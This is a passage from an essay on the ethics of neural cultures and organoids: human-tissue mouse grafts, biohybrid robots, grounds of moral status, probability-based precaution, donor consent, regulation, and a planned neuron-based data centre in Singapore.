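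A better experiment would use two kinds of stimulation that differed only in predictability, with the same number of pulses, strength and duration. The two kinds in the Pong experiment differed in other ways too. The culture's activity could then determine which kind it received, with scrambled feedback as a control. If the culture avoided the random kind, that would show that unpredictability affected its behaviour. Avoidance alone would not settle whether it felt anything, since Grau's spinal cords also avoided shocks.

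A test for mood would go further. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl trained rats to press a lever for food at one tone and not to press it at another, to avoid a burst of noise. Rats that then lived in unpredictable conditions were slower to press when they heard an ambiguous tone close to the food tone, as if they expected less from it. An experimenter could train a culture to treat slow pulses as a sign of food and fast ones as a sign of a barrier, expose it to an hour of random stimulation, and then test it with a rate in between. A change mainly in the response to this ambiguous rate would look more like a bad mood than tired cells, because fatigue should weaken every response. That result would deserve attention in tissue that also had some of the deep structures involved in emotion. In a flat culture it would be weak evidence, because an artificial network could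 learn the same bias.

### Mice with human tissue in place of a cortex

Tests that work well in ordinary animals can become unreliable in animals with altered brains. In September 2026, a team led by Pașca (Kaganovsky et al.) described in *Nature* a strain of mice in which human tissue had replaced most of the cortex.

According to Cottier's *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds* (2026), the researchers deleted a gene that controls the formation of the cortex and hippocampus, so the mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. They then put four human organoids of about 100,000 neurons each into the empty space. Over the next few months these grew to about four million neurons, and some sent fibres as far as the spinal cord. Qubit's *Emberi agyszövettel élő egereket hoztak létre a Stanford kutatói* (2026) adds that the mice were two days old at the operation,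 and that three months later more than 90 per cent of their cortical tissue was human.

This was far from a human brain in a mouse. The team had removed about 14 million mouse neurons, according to WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), so the graft replaced fewer than a third of them. The human cells did not form the layers of a normal cortex. Pașca calls the grafts "not miniature brains" in International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*.

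The team compared ordinary mice, mice without most of their cortex, and mice with the human graft. The mice without a cortex moved surprisingly well but forgot which arms of a maze they had already visited. Mice with the graft did better than chance at this, according to Qubit. The graft also made the mice vulnerable to low oxygen, as humans are. Five hours with too little oxygen badly damaged the human tissue and the animals' balance, but had no lasting effect on ordinary mice.

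Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, discusses what the behavioural results could mean for the animals' welfare. All three groups withdrew from heat and touch in much the same way. But a mouse can pull its paw away using its spinal cord, which the team had left alone. One would therefore expect the same result whether the graft had no effect on pain, made it worse or made it milder.

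Two other results could be signs of anxiety. The mice with grafts spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than either of the other groups, and stood up on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Frightened mice tend to keep to the walls and explore less. Anil Seth and Nita Farahany, a law professor and philosopher who sat on the study's external ethics board, pointed out both results in a commentary that Lavazza discusses.

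In an analysis of spontaneous behaviour as a whole, the mice with grafts fell between the other two groups, as expected if the graft had restored part of what was missing. The first result doesn't fit this pattern, because they avoided the centre more than the mice with no graft did. The graft or the operation seems to have moved their behaviour in a new direction instead of back towards normal.

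Either fear or poor coordination could explain this behaviour. The groups also differed in coordination, and an unsteady mouse might keep close to a wall and avoid standing up. Researchers could test for fear by giving a drug such as diazepam, which makes anxious mice venture into the centre. But they learned to interpret the drug's effects in mice with a mouse cortex. In these animals it would also act on immature human tissue, so the result might not mean what it usually does.

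Farahany and Seth accept that the behaviour doesn't establish distress. They want researchers to reassess the animals at preset intervals, in case familiar signs become less reliable as the graft grows. Lavazza agrees, and argues that sentience itself may change with the graft, so we can't infer it from the animal's species. The mice might suffer more than before, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. They might also suffer as much as before but lose the usual ways of showing it, so a mouse that looks calm could still be suffering.

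Pașca has argued that there is no need to fear human consciousness in these mice, because their brains are small and the evolutionary distance between the species is enormous. He may well be right, but the graft could make a mouse worse off without making it more like a person. It is also unclear how much the graft affects the rest of the brain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich says that the team has shown anatomical integration well, but not functional integration. The better maze scores suggest that the graft has some effect, but they don't show that it contributes to feeling.

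The team stopped the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. WYSO reports that this was before the cells could form a connection that researchers who study human development consider a hallmark of consciousness. That limit makes sense for experience that might arise in the human tissue. But the mouse had its deeper brain structures from birth, and if Merker is right about the midbrain, it could have suffered at any point in the study.

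Researchers studying the mice could compare them with ordinary mice and draw on decades of work on how frightened mice behave. A robot with neurons in its control loop has no ordinary counterpart, and there is no established research on how such a robot behaves when it is well.

### What could make a robot a moral patient

Even if researchers could answer every question about feeling, people would still disagree about which features give a being moral status. To see how much depends on the answer, imagine three robots in a school that avoid walls and roll towards any child who calls. Nobody can tell them apart by watching, but a flat culture of rat neurons controls one, a similar culture of human neurons controls another, and a chip controls the third.

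| Ground of moral status | Rat neurons | Human neurons | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Only if something feels good or bad to the culture | The same | Only if something feels good or bad to a system on a chip |
| Consciousness without valence | Only if the culture has experiences | The same | Only if a system on a chip has experiences |
| Desires, plans or agency | No sign of any | No sign of any | No sign of any, though software could add planning |
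| Human origin | No | Yes, if human cells are enough | No |
| Relations with others | Yes, if the children's attachment is enough | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

The argument that moral status depends on sentience goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote of animals that the question is not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer. The makers of DishBrain and a group of ethicists cite him in a joint paper on computing with living cells. Their co-author Tamra Lysaght concludes in Science in Public's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?* that a biological computer could show human-like intelligence and still have no moral status. On this view, the species of the cells matters only if it affects what the culture can feel, and there is no evidence that a thin layer of human neurons feels more than one of rat neurons. The chip might have a weaker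 or stronger claim to moral status than either culture, depending on whether the material matters. If the chip and the cultures all had feelings, somebody would also have to compare the strength of those feelings, which Fischer and Sebo (2023) call difficult but potentially tractable in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*.

Chalmers thinks that sentience in this sense is too narrow a requirement. In his book *Reality+* (2022) he imagines beings he calls Vulcans, who are conscious and think about science and philosophy but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one just to save time, and concludes that consciousness matters even without valence. A sceptic could reply that we react this way because the Vulcans have projects. It is much less clear that destroying the patch-of-blue creature, which has none, would wrong it. Lavazza and Reichlin doubt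 that such cases will arise, because they find it hard to see how a being could have experiences without any of them feeling pleasant or unpleasant.

Other philosophers base moral status on desires, plans and the ability to act for reasons. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Jeff Sebo suggests that AI systems might one day have both welfare interests of the kind that generate rights and agency of the kind that generates duties. The school robots don't obviously have either. When a child calls, they come because an engineer built them to, and the cultures would keep firing whether or not anyone called. Lavazza and Reichlin object to requiring advanced abilities for moral status, since that would exclude many animals and people who have lost the ability to plan their lives. Their objection is much weaker against the view that agency is one of several ways to qualify.

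Only one of these grounds, human origin, clearly separates the human culture from the rat culture, and it has strongly influenced public debate. DishBrain's makers and the ethicists observe in *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) that the ethical literature on brain tissue has focused overwhelmingly on human cells. One reason, according to the bioethicist Josephine Johnston in The Hastings Center's *Josephine Johnston in STAT News*, is that we allow research on mice partly because they aren't human, so adding human brain tissue to them makes that permission look less secure. Farahany said "probably so" when asked whether the Stanford mice deserve greater care than other mice.

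However, the human origin of cells is a weak ground for moral status. In *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, the bioethicist Karola Kreitmair (2023) points out that scientists also grow miniature human livers, kidneys and prostates, and that the ethical discussion of these is about the donor's consent. HeLa cells have multiplied in laboratories since a surgeon took them from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. People rightly complain about how doctors and companies treated her and her family, but hardly anyone thinks the cells themselves have been wronged.

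A defender could answer that permanently unconscious patients matter morally, perhaps because they are human. But such patients are members of the human species with histories and families, unlike a layer of neurons made from someone's blood. Lavazza and Reichlin suggest more cautiously that a sentient human organoid might rank above a mouse or a parrot, as we generally rank a human individual above an animal. The comparison holds only if an organoid resembles a human individual in the respect that matters, and someone who doubts the ranking would dispute that. If the organoid felt no more than the mouse did, it is hard to say why it should matter more.

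The last ground is relations with others. Some philosophers think a being gains moral status by interacting with those who already have it. A related view, ethical behaviourism, holds that we should judge moral status by observable behaviour, which would give all three school robots the same status. Lavazza and Reichlin reply that an organoid with no way to interact might still suffer. They also cite Leonard Dung's objection that the view confuses what gives a being moral status with the signs we recognise it by.

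Biohybrid robots add their own problem because one culture can be swapped for another. If the school's technician did this overnight, the children would greet the robot as usual the next morning. Their attachment is to the robot, so it can't easily explain why either culture should matter. Smashing the robot in front of the children might still be wrong, but only because it would wrong them.

### A robot with as many neurons as a person

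Warwick asked whether a robot with about as many human neurons as a person's brain could or should have rights similar to a person's. Taken literally, the question is only about the number of neurons. Some 430,000 CL1 units would together hold as many neurons as a human brain, but few people would think a warehouse of separate units had the rights of a person.

Warwick presumably had one connected brain in mind, but even then the number of neurons doesn't determine moral status. The woman who was born without a cerebellum had perhaps a fifth of the usual number, and nobody would suggest that she had fewer rights. If the number did determine moral status, an African elephant would rank above a human. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human figure, with nearly all of them in the cerebellum.

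Warwick could reply that he meant human neurons, which excludes the elephant. But then the question depends on the cells being human, and a huge sheet of human neurons that felt nothing would have little more claim to rights than a dish of HeLa cells. He also asked whether creatures with a million times as many human neurons as a person might take over all future decisions from ordinary humans. That would depend on their abilities and on how much power people gave them, and the number of neurons would be a poor guide to either.

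His question is better if we change what the robot shares with a person. Suppose the tissue were organised like a human brain, and the robot remembered its past, dreaded being switched off and cared about its friends. It would then qualify on almost every ground in the table, and denying it basic rights because it had a robot's body would be hard to defend. Someone who bases moral status on sentience would also have to protect the same robot with a chip in place of the tissue, if they believed its feelings were real. Similar rights needn't be identical, however. A right not to be tortured would matter to any being that could suffer, but a right to vote would be useless to one that couldn't understand an election.

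### Degrees of consciousness and degrees of status

The level of consciousness might seem a better scale for moral status than the number of neurons. Many people think a person has higher moral status than a mouse, and doctors speak of higher and lower levels of consciousness in patients. An index such as PCI expresses those levels as a number. A committee could then measure an organoid's PCI and use it to assign the organoid a degree of moral status and choose suitable protections.

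Kreitmair calls this a neat picture and argues that it rests on a mistake:

1. If a being has an experience, the experience has some definite content, such as a dim light or a loud noise.
2. The content can be richer, brighter or more varied, but either there is something it is like to be the being at that moment or there isn't.
3. So consciousness doesn't come in degrees, and there are no degrees of it to match with degrees of moral status.
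4. A measurement of the "level" of consciousness therefore can't tell a committee how much protection an organoid deserves.

She cites Bayne and colleagues' example of a sighted person, who may be conscious of more than a blind person but is not more conscious.

Kreitmair proposes that the content of experience matters instead. She imagines one being that can experience only light or dark, and another with a thousand possible experiences. They are equally conscious, but she thinks the death of the second would be a greater loss, even if neither ever did anything. PCI wouldn't help distinguish them, because it reduces a pattern of activity to a single number and leaves out what the experience is like. She doubts that any known brain measure could show this for an organoid, and concludes that we need some other way of deciding how to protect it.

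A defender of the neat picture can accept most of this and still keep a scale. Kreitmair's view allows moral status to vary with the number and complexity of a being's possible experiences, which come in degrees. If PCI tended to rise with the richness of experience, a committee could use it as a rough guide without believing in levels of consciousness. Minimally conscious patients have lower PCI values, which fits that idea but doesn't establish it. Kreitmair could answer that nobody has checked the link in an organoid, and that richness can't be all that matters, because a rich experience may be blissful or terrible.

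That answer creates a difficulty for Kreitmair's proposal. Suppose one being can experience a thousand shades of blue, and another can experience only agony and relief. Counting experiences favours the first, but most people would worry far more about the second. Kreitmair considers giving special weight to pleasure and suffering, but thinks it may be premature. She suggests that an unpleasant state might not distress a being with no sense of one moment following another.

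Memory and anticipation make much human suffering worse, but pain seems bad while it lasts even if it is later forgotten. Few of us would agree to surgery under a drug that only stopped us from remembering the pain. One could instead follow the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that equal suffering counts equally whoever has it. We could then compare how much beings can suffer, and what they would lose by dying, without first ranking their moral status. For the culture in a robot, a committee would need to know the worst thing the culture could feel, which neither PCI nor a count of its possible experiences would reveal.

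## How to act while the question is unsettled

People who keep neural cultures have to decide how to stimulate them, what to connect them to and when to discard them before philosophers agree on whether the cultures can feel. In other fields, people often handle this kind of uncertainty by estimating a probability. An engineer can close a bridge because the chance of failure is large enough, without knowing that it will fail. A committee responsible for a biohybrid robot could likewise estimate how likely the culture is to feel anything and decide which precautions make sense at that probability.

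### Turning disagreement into a probability

Chandaria and colleagues offer the most detailed recent method, designed for AI systems. They distinguish five levels at which someone can describe a system:

1. its outward behaviour
2. the computations it carries out
3. its intrinsic causal structure, or how its parts physically affect one another
4. its organisation as an organism
5. the interaction between the organism and its surroundings

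The critical level is the second in global workspace theory, for example, and the third in integrated information theory. To assess a system, a user first assigns each level a probability of being the critical one, then judges how far the system shows the indicators of consciousness at each level. A Bayesian model combines the two into an overall probability, which is in effect a weighted average.

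In the model, two systems that match at a finer level of description also match at the coarser ones, but systems that behave alike can be quite different inside. Evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation therefore counts for more than evidence about its behaviour.

Chandaria and colleagues first checked that the model gave sensible results for a human and a thermostat. Their results for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and this spread came as much from which level they treated as critical as from how they read the evidence. They offer the range only as an illustration, so reporting that scientists put the chance of a conscious chatbot at between 1 and 80 per cent would misrepresent them.

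### A worked example with invented numbers

A simpler calculation shows how this works for robots. It uses three views in place of five levels, and every number in it is stipulated. Besides functionalism, it includes an organism-level view, on which consciousness requires a living body that keeps itself going, and a cell-level view, on which the chemistry of living neurons could be enough. The overall probability is

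**P(conscious) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃**

where each weight w is the probability that a view is correct, and each score s is the probability that the system is conscious if that view is correct.

| View | First weights | Second weights | Score of a neural culture | Score of a chip-driven robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Organism-level biology | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0 |
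| Cell-level biology | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 |

With the first weights, the totals are:

- culture: 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108
- chip: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02

With the second weights, they are:

- culture: 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0206
- chip: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

The chip-driven robot starts out nearly twice as likely to be conscious as the culture and ends up about half as likely, although nobody has learned anything new about either. If the organism-level view keeps its weight of 0.4, the ranking reverses when the weight on functionalism falls below about 0.31. Few people could confidently say whether their own credence in functionalism is 0.28 or 0.34, so a committee shouldn't rely on the ranking.

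The totals themselves moved much less, and all four lie between 0.01 and 0.021. They could move more with other scores. If the culture scored 0.5 on the cell-level view, its total would be about 0.10 with the first weights and 0.20 with the second. Anyone who wanted to give such a high score would have to explain which part of a neuron's chemistry justified it, and whether liver cells share that chemistry.

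The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the three views is correct, so a careful user would reserve some probability for all three being wrong. The result is a probability of consciousness. To get the probability of sentience, we multiply it by the chance that a conscious culture's experiences would feel good or bad. If that chance were a half, 0.0108 would become 0.0054.

### From a probability to a decision

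In its simplest form, the rule for acting on such a number is to take a precaution if

**p × h × r > c**

where p is the probability of sentience, h is the harm to the system if it is sentient, r is the share of that harm the precaution would prevent, and c is the precaution's cost.

An engineer who worries that the random pulses after a miss in Pong are unpleasant could replace them with silence. Kagan's team found that cultures improved less when silence replaced the usual feedback, so the engineer would have to decide whether avoiding a possible harm was worth the worse performance.

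The biggest unknown in the formula is h. A 1 per cent chance of harm hardly matters if the harm is mild discomfort, but it might justify giving up the experiment if the harm is prolonged agony. We can't tell which is closer to the truth.

The number of cultures also matters. Suppose 1,000 similar units each had a 1 per cent chance of being sentient. Because the cells and equipment are much the same in every unit, most likely none of the cultures feels anything, but if one does, most of them probably do, rather than only ten or so. Adding units therefore barely raises the probability that something has gone wrong, but makes the harm much greater if it has.

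Chandaria and colleagues discuss the harm that could follow from either mistake about machine consciousness. Wrongly treating a machine as conscious may divert money and attention from humans and animals that need them, while wrongly treating it as unconscious may cause suffering on an enormous scale, because anyone can copy a program and run it many times. The risk of mass suffering grows more slowly with neural cultures, since a technician has to grow each one from cells and keep it fed.

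### Two versions of precaution

In 2022 the philosopher Takuya Niikawa and three colleagues proposed assuming that brain organoids are conscious. Cottier explains in *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* that this lets them set aside whether organoids are conscious, which nobody can answer, and ask what kind of experience an organoid might have. How we should treat an organoid then depends on valence, meaning whether its experience feels good or bad. They suggest that the more a system resembles us, the more its experience is likely to resemble ours. An organoid that models the visual cortex might dimly sense a flash of light, which would not obviously harm it, while one that models the limbic system, which is important for emotion, might have primitive feelings.

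Unlike a blanket ban, the proposal gives researchers a reason to be more careful with some kinds of tissue than others. But if we assume that a flat culture of cortical neurons is conscious, we still have to find out whether anything feels bad to it, and we have no better test for that than we have for consciousness.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch starts from the evidence instead. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. A system that falls short but raises reasonable concern is an investigation priority, which means scientists should study it further.

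If a system is a candidate, the next step is to choose proportionate measures. Birch asks whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar cases. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to make these judgements after hearing from experts, because scientists have no special authority over how much risk a society should accept.

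Birch's review of octopuses and crabs for the British government was based on the same approach. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' May 2026 report *Neural organoids* cites Birch and Browning's principle that uncertainty about sentience should not delay proportionate protection against severe threats to welfare.

A flat culture steering a robot doesn't seem to meet either of Birch's conditions. It lacks the structures that most theories require, and nobody knows what would harm it, so it is an investigation priority at most. An organoid with a working brainstem and sleep-wake cycles would be a candidate under his brainstem rule. Someone who accepts integrated information theory might consider the flat culture a candidate too, so its status depends partly on who decides which theories are credible.

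Birch's demand for consistency is awkward for laboratories that use rat neurons, because taking neurons from rat embryos ordinarily means killing the pregnant mother. Hardly anyone doubts that rats are sentient, so a laboratory that worries about the culture has even more reason to worry about the mother.

### Objections to precaution

The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki criticised this kind of reasoning in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (2021), a commentary on an article by Greely that asked what we should do if a laboratory model of the brain became too good. Żuradzki argued that rules based on the vague idea of a "too good" model would have more complicated and less intuitive consequences than Greely suggested. He drew on philosophical work about how to act when we don't know which moral view is right.

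A committee might be unsure about a fact, such as whether a culture feels pain, or about a principle, such as whether human origin gives cells moral status. Precaution about facts is familiar from medicine and engineering. But if small doubts about principles also required precaution, the committee would have to protect whatever any half-plausible moral view protects. For example, someone who gave a 5 per cent chance to the view that human embryos have full moral status might have to oppose all research that destroys them, though many people with such doubts don't think they must oppose it. Birch largely avoids this problem because his precautions rest on a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which people with very different moral views accept.

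Another objection is that precaution could slow medical research. Cottier quotes Farahany, who calls organoid research "our best hope" for relieving much of the suffering that brain disorders cause. At a conference on organoids at Asilomar, California, in November 2025, advocates for patients with Rett syndrome, Alzheimer's disease and other conditions made clear they did not want the research to slow. But the Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that they also wanted oversight strong enough to prevent ethical failures that could derail the work.

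The ethicist Alex McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, takes this objection furthest. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good treatments for brain disorders need accurate models of the brain, and some studies may need models that undergo stress.
2. The changes that make a model more accurate, such as joining organoids and giving them sensory input, also make it more likely to be conscious.
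3. Nobody knows where consciousness begins, and finding out would mean trying to create it.
4. Society already accepts some animal suffering for the sake of medicine.
5. Researchers should therefore accept the risk of making organoids suffer, and should not have to stop if an organoid becomes conscious.

McKeown admits that his view puts human welfare first and could be called speciesist. His comparison with animals also doesn't fully support his view, because animal researchers have to limit suffering and set humane endpoints, at which an experiment must stop. If organoids are like laboratory animals, they should have such endpoints too. His argument rests on the prospect of new treatments, so it doesn't justify making tissue suffer to steer a toy or detect fraud.

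Strict rules for organoids could also harm animals if researchers went back to using mice. Organoid research uses mice too, because researchers often grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel that comes from mouse tumours. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites an estimate that one mouse yields enough for between 64 and 192 organoids. Since it is very doubtful that organoids suffer, a precaution that protected them but killed more mice would probably do more harm than good.

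Another worry is that there might be no limit to what precaution covers. If something qualifies for protection whenever nobody can rule out that it is conscious, panpsychists and followers of Lane could demand protection for kidney cells and bacteria, and some functionalists could demand it for ordinary software. A threshold prevents this only if it requires positive evidence. Birch's test requires it, as would a rule that ignored probabilities below a set figure, though people would disagree about what the figure should be. Ignoring low probabilities could also go badly wrong if a project involved millions of cultures, so a committee should consider the project's scale as well as the tissue.

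### Precautions for a culture in a robot

A laboratory or company could choose from several kinds of practical rule.

| Rule | What it might mean for the robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on size | No culture above a set number of neurons | A limit of a million would allow a fly's brain and forbid a cerebellum, though the fly is the better candidate |
| Limit on structure | No working brainstem or pain circuits without special review | It relies on current theories about which structures matter |
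| Monitoring | Regular recordings, with the encoder and decoder disconnected | Nobody has validated the tests on tissue in a dish |
| Anaesthesia | An anaesthetic before a damaging procedure or before disposal | A silenced culture can't steer, and nobody knows which dose would prevent suffering |
| Stopping criteria | End the experiment if the tissue shows signs chosen in advance | Someone has to choose the signs and be willing to act on them |

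A size limit is easy to enforce but a poor guide to sentience. The philosophers Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu suggest a more flexible rule, that researchers should make no more organoids than they need, make them no more complex than the research requires, and use them only when the expected benefits justify the possible harm. Under this rule, an engineer who only wants a robot to avoid walls would have no reason to add tissue that models emotion.

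The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests that a future framework could require extra ethical review for research with certain features, including greater biological complexity, an aim such as replicating responses to pain, and a connection to a computer system that lets the tissue interact with its surroundings. Every biohybrid robot has the last of these. It is a sensible trigger for review, because interaction removes one of the objections to consciousness in isolated tissue. A ban on all research with this feature would be too broad, since connecting a flat culture to a few electrodes and wheels doesn't make it a plausible subject of pain.

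Participants at the Asilomar Conference wanted to monitor organoids before clear evidence of sentience appears. They proposed comparing the complexity of organoids with that of animals likely to be sentient, and watching for sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal states. None of these would prove sentience, since even flat cultures respond to stimuli. But regular records would show whether a new method of growing the tissue had changed its activity, which a single test could not show.

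Anaesthesia would be a useful precaution mainly at the end of an experiment, or while a researcher deliberately damaged the robot's brain tissue. The choice of drug matters, since people under ketamine often have vivid experiences. Low electrical activity under anaesthesia would be mildly reassuring, but it couldn't confirm that suffering had stopped in tissue that had never shown any sign of it.

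Stopping criteria work best if people who don't stand to gain from the experiment choose them before it begins. A laboratory might stop if the tissue developed sleep-wake cycles, or if its PCI rose to a high level and then fell under the same anaesthetics that lower it in people. The laboratory would also have to decide whether stopping means ending the stimulation or destroying the tissue. Ending the stimulation could leave sentient tissue alive with nothing to experience but its own activity. Destroying the tissue would prevent suffering, but might still be wrong if its life had value.

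### What donors agree to

Most human neural cultures come from cells that somebody donated, often years earlier. The donor's wishes matter even if the cells feel nothing. If the culture is sentient, the donor's consent doesn't settle how we may treat it, because a donor can't waive the interests of a being that others later make from the donated cells.

Biobanks, which store donated tissue and supply it to researchers, usually ask donors to consent to a broad range of future research. This is practical because stem cell lines can last indefinitely and nobody can foresee every use. But some donors who would support research on dementia might object to having their cells grown into a brain model, or to having that model transplanted into a mouse or used in a computer. Participants at Asilomar thought that using human brain tissue for computing might trouble donors for religious reasons or because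 it seemed to violate the tissue's dignity. They also expected some donors to worry that an organoid could keep their memories, a fear with no scientific basis.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes two alternatives. With tiered consent, donors select the kinds of use they allow from a list. With dynamic consent, the biobank stays in touch and donors can change their choices as new uses appear. Both give donors more control, but cost more and require the biobank to trace people who may not want further contact. Withdrawing consent may also be impossible in practice once a laboratory has turned the cells into a cell line and distributed it.

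The Nuffield Council on Bioethics asks institutions and biobanks to mention neural organoids and similar models in their consent forms where such uses are realistic. If the cells might end up in a commercial computer, the form should say so too, because a donor could reasonably agree to the first use but refuse the second.

### What the guidelines require, and of whom

The main international guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). They sort research by the review it needs, from simple reporting to specialised oversight, and prohibit some of it. They ask little of researchers working on neural organoids. They say there is no evidence so far of consciousness or pain perception, and advise researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together. In its most recent update, ISSCR (2025) revised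 only the parts on stem-cell models of embryos.

These guidelines are not law, though a university, funder or journal can require researchers to follow them. The guidelines also cover research done by companies, but a company that pays for its own work and doesn't need to publish may answer to no one who can enforce them.

National laws leave similar gaps. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act covers the collection of cells from donors but excludes material created outside the body, such as stem cell lines made from blood and the neurons grown from them. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) says organoid research falls within its remit if it involves people or their tissue. In the United States, research committees mostly review work on human subjects or animals, and organoids are neither, as Greely points out in The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*. A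 few university stem-cell committees have filled this gap by reviewing all neural organoid research, according to The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation*. Privately funded work can avoid the conditions that come with federal money.

China went further in April 2025, when a national ethics committee issued guidelines on human organoids. They call for specialised review, dynamic consent and several methods of monitoring for signs of consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity. But they set no numerical thresholds, so a laboratory that measured something unusual would still have to decide for itself whether to stop.

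Companies that rent out neurons set some of their own rules. According to Clubic's *À Singapour, ce data center utilise des neurones humains*, Cortical Labs asks customers to obtain ethics approval before they use a CL1. A university researcher can apply to an ethics committee, but an independent developer may not have one to apply to. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that gives customers remote access to its neural cultures, doesn't require them to disclose what they use the cultures for.

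The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks that new British legislation would be premature, since current organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. It instead recommends guidance for both public and private research, and wants universities and companies to log every project that uses neural organoids or similar models. In July 2026 the British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026) reported that participants at a meeting had agreed to form an alliance to write the guidance, which should cover sentience and monitoring. The alliance should name flat cultures explicitly, because a company could otherwise argue that neurons spread on a chip are not an organoid.

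### The planned site in Singapore

Cortical Labs and DayOne plan to install up to 1,000 CL1 units in Singapore, but by August 2026 they had installed only 20. The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore’s newest data centre needs to be fed* reports that these went live on 16 July, and that the planned expansion depends on regulatory approval and on tests of energy efficiency and safety. DayOne (2026) still calls the installation a prototype. According to Computer Weekly's *Neurons over silicon*, the partners next plan to run a trial inside one of DayOne's commercial data centres, and to expand only if it succeeds.

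Chong says the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application". In Melbourne, around 20 customers already pay for access to the company's 120 units, at US$2,200 a month per unit. Commercial use changes which precautions are proportionate, because medical researchers can weigh a small risk of causing suffering against the hope of a treatment, whereas data centre operators have to weigh it against benefits such as cheaper computing or lower energy use.

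Even the energy benefit is uncertain. The Straits Times reports 30 watts per unit, including life support, while Clubic reports 850 to 1,000 watts. Either one of these figures is wrong or they measure different things. Clubic also notes that the company hasn't published the energy used per task, which a customer would need to compare neurons with chips fairly.

Expanding to a thousand units wouldn't by itself make any of the cultures more likely to be sentient, because they would still be separate, but changing what the units contain might. Patani, who runs the Singapore laboratory, wants to identify which neurons and support cells work best together and manufacture them for data centres. If a future mixture developed more of the organisation that theories of consciousness require, the company would have a strong financial reason to overlook it once 1,000 units were earning money. Singapore's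 regulators could guard against this by requiring an independent review for approval whenever the company changes the type or structure of its tissue.
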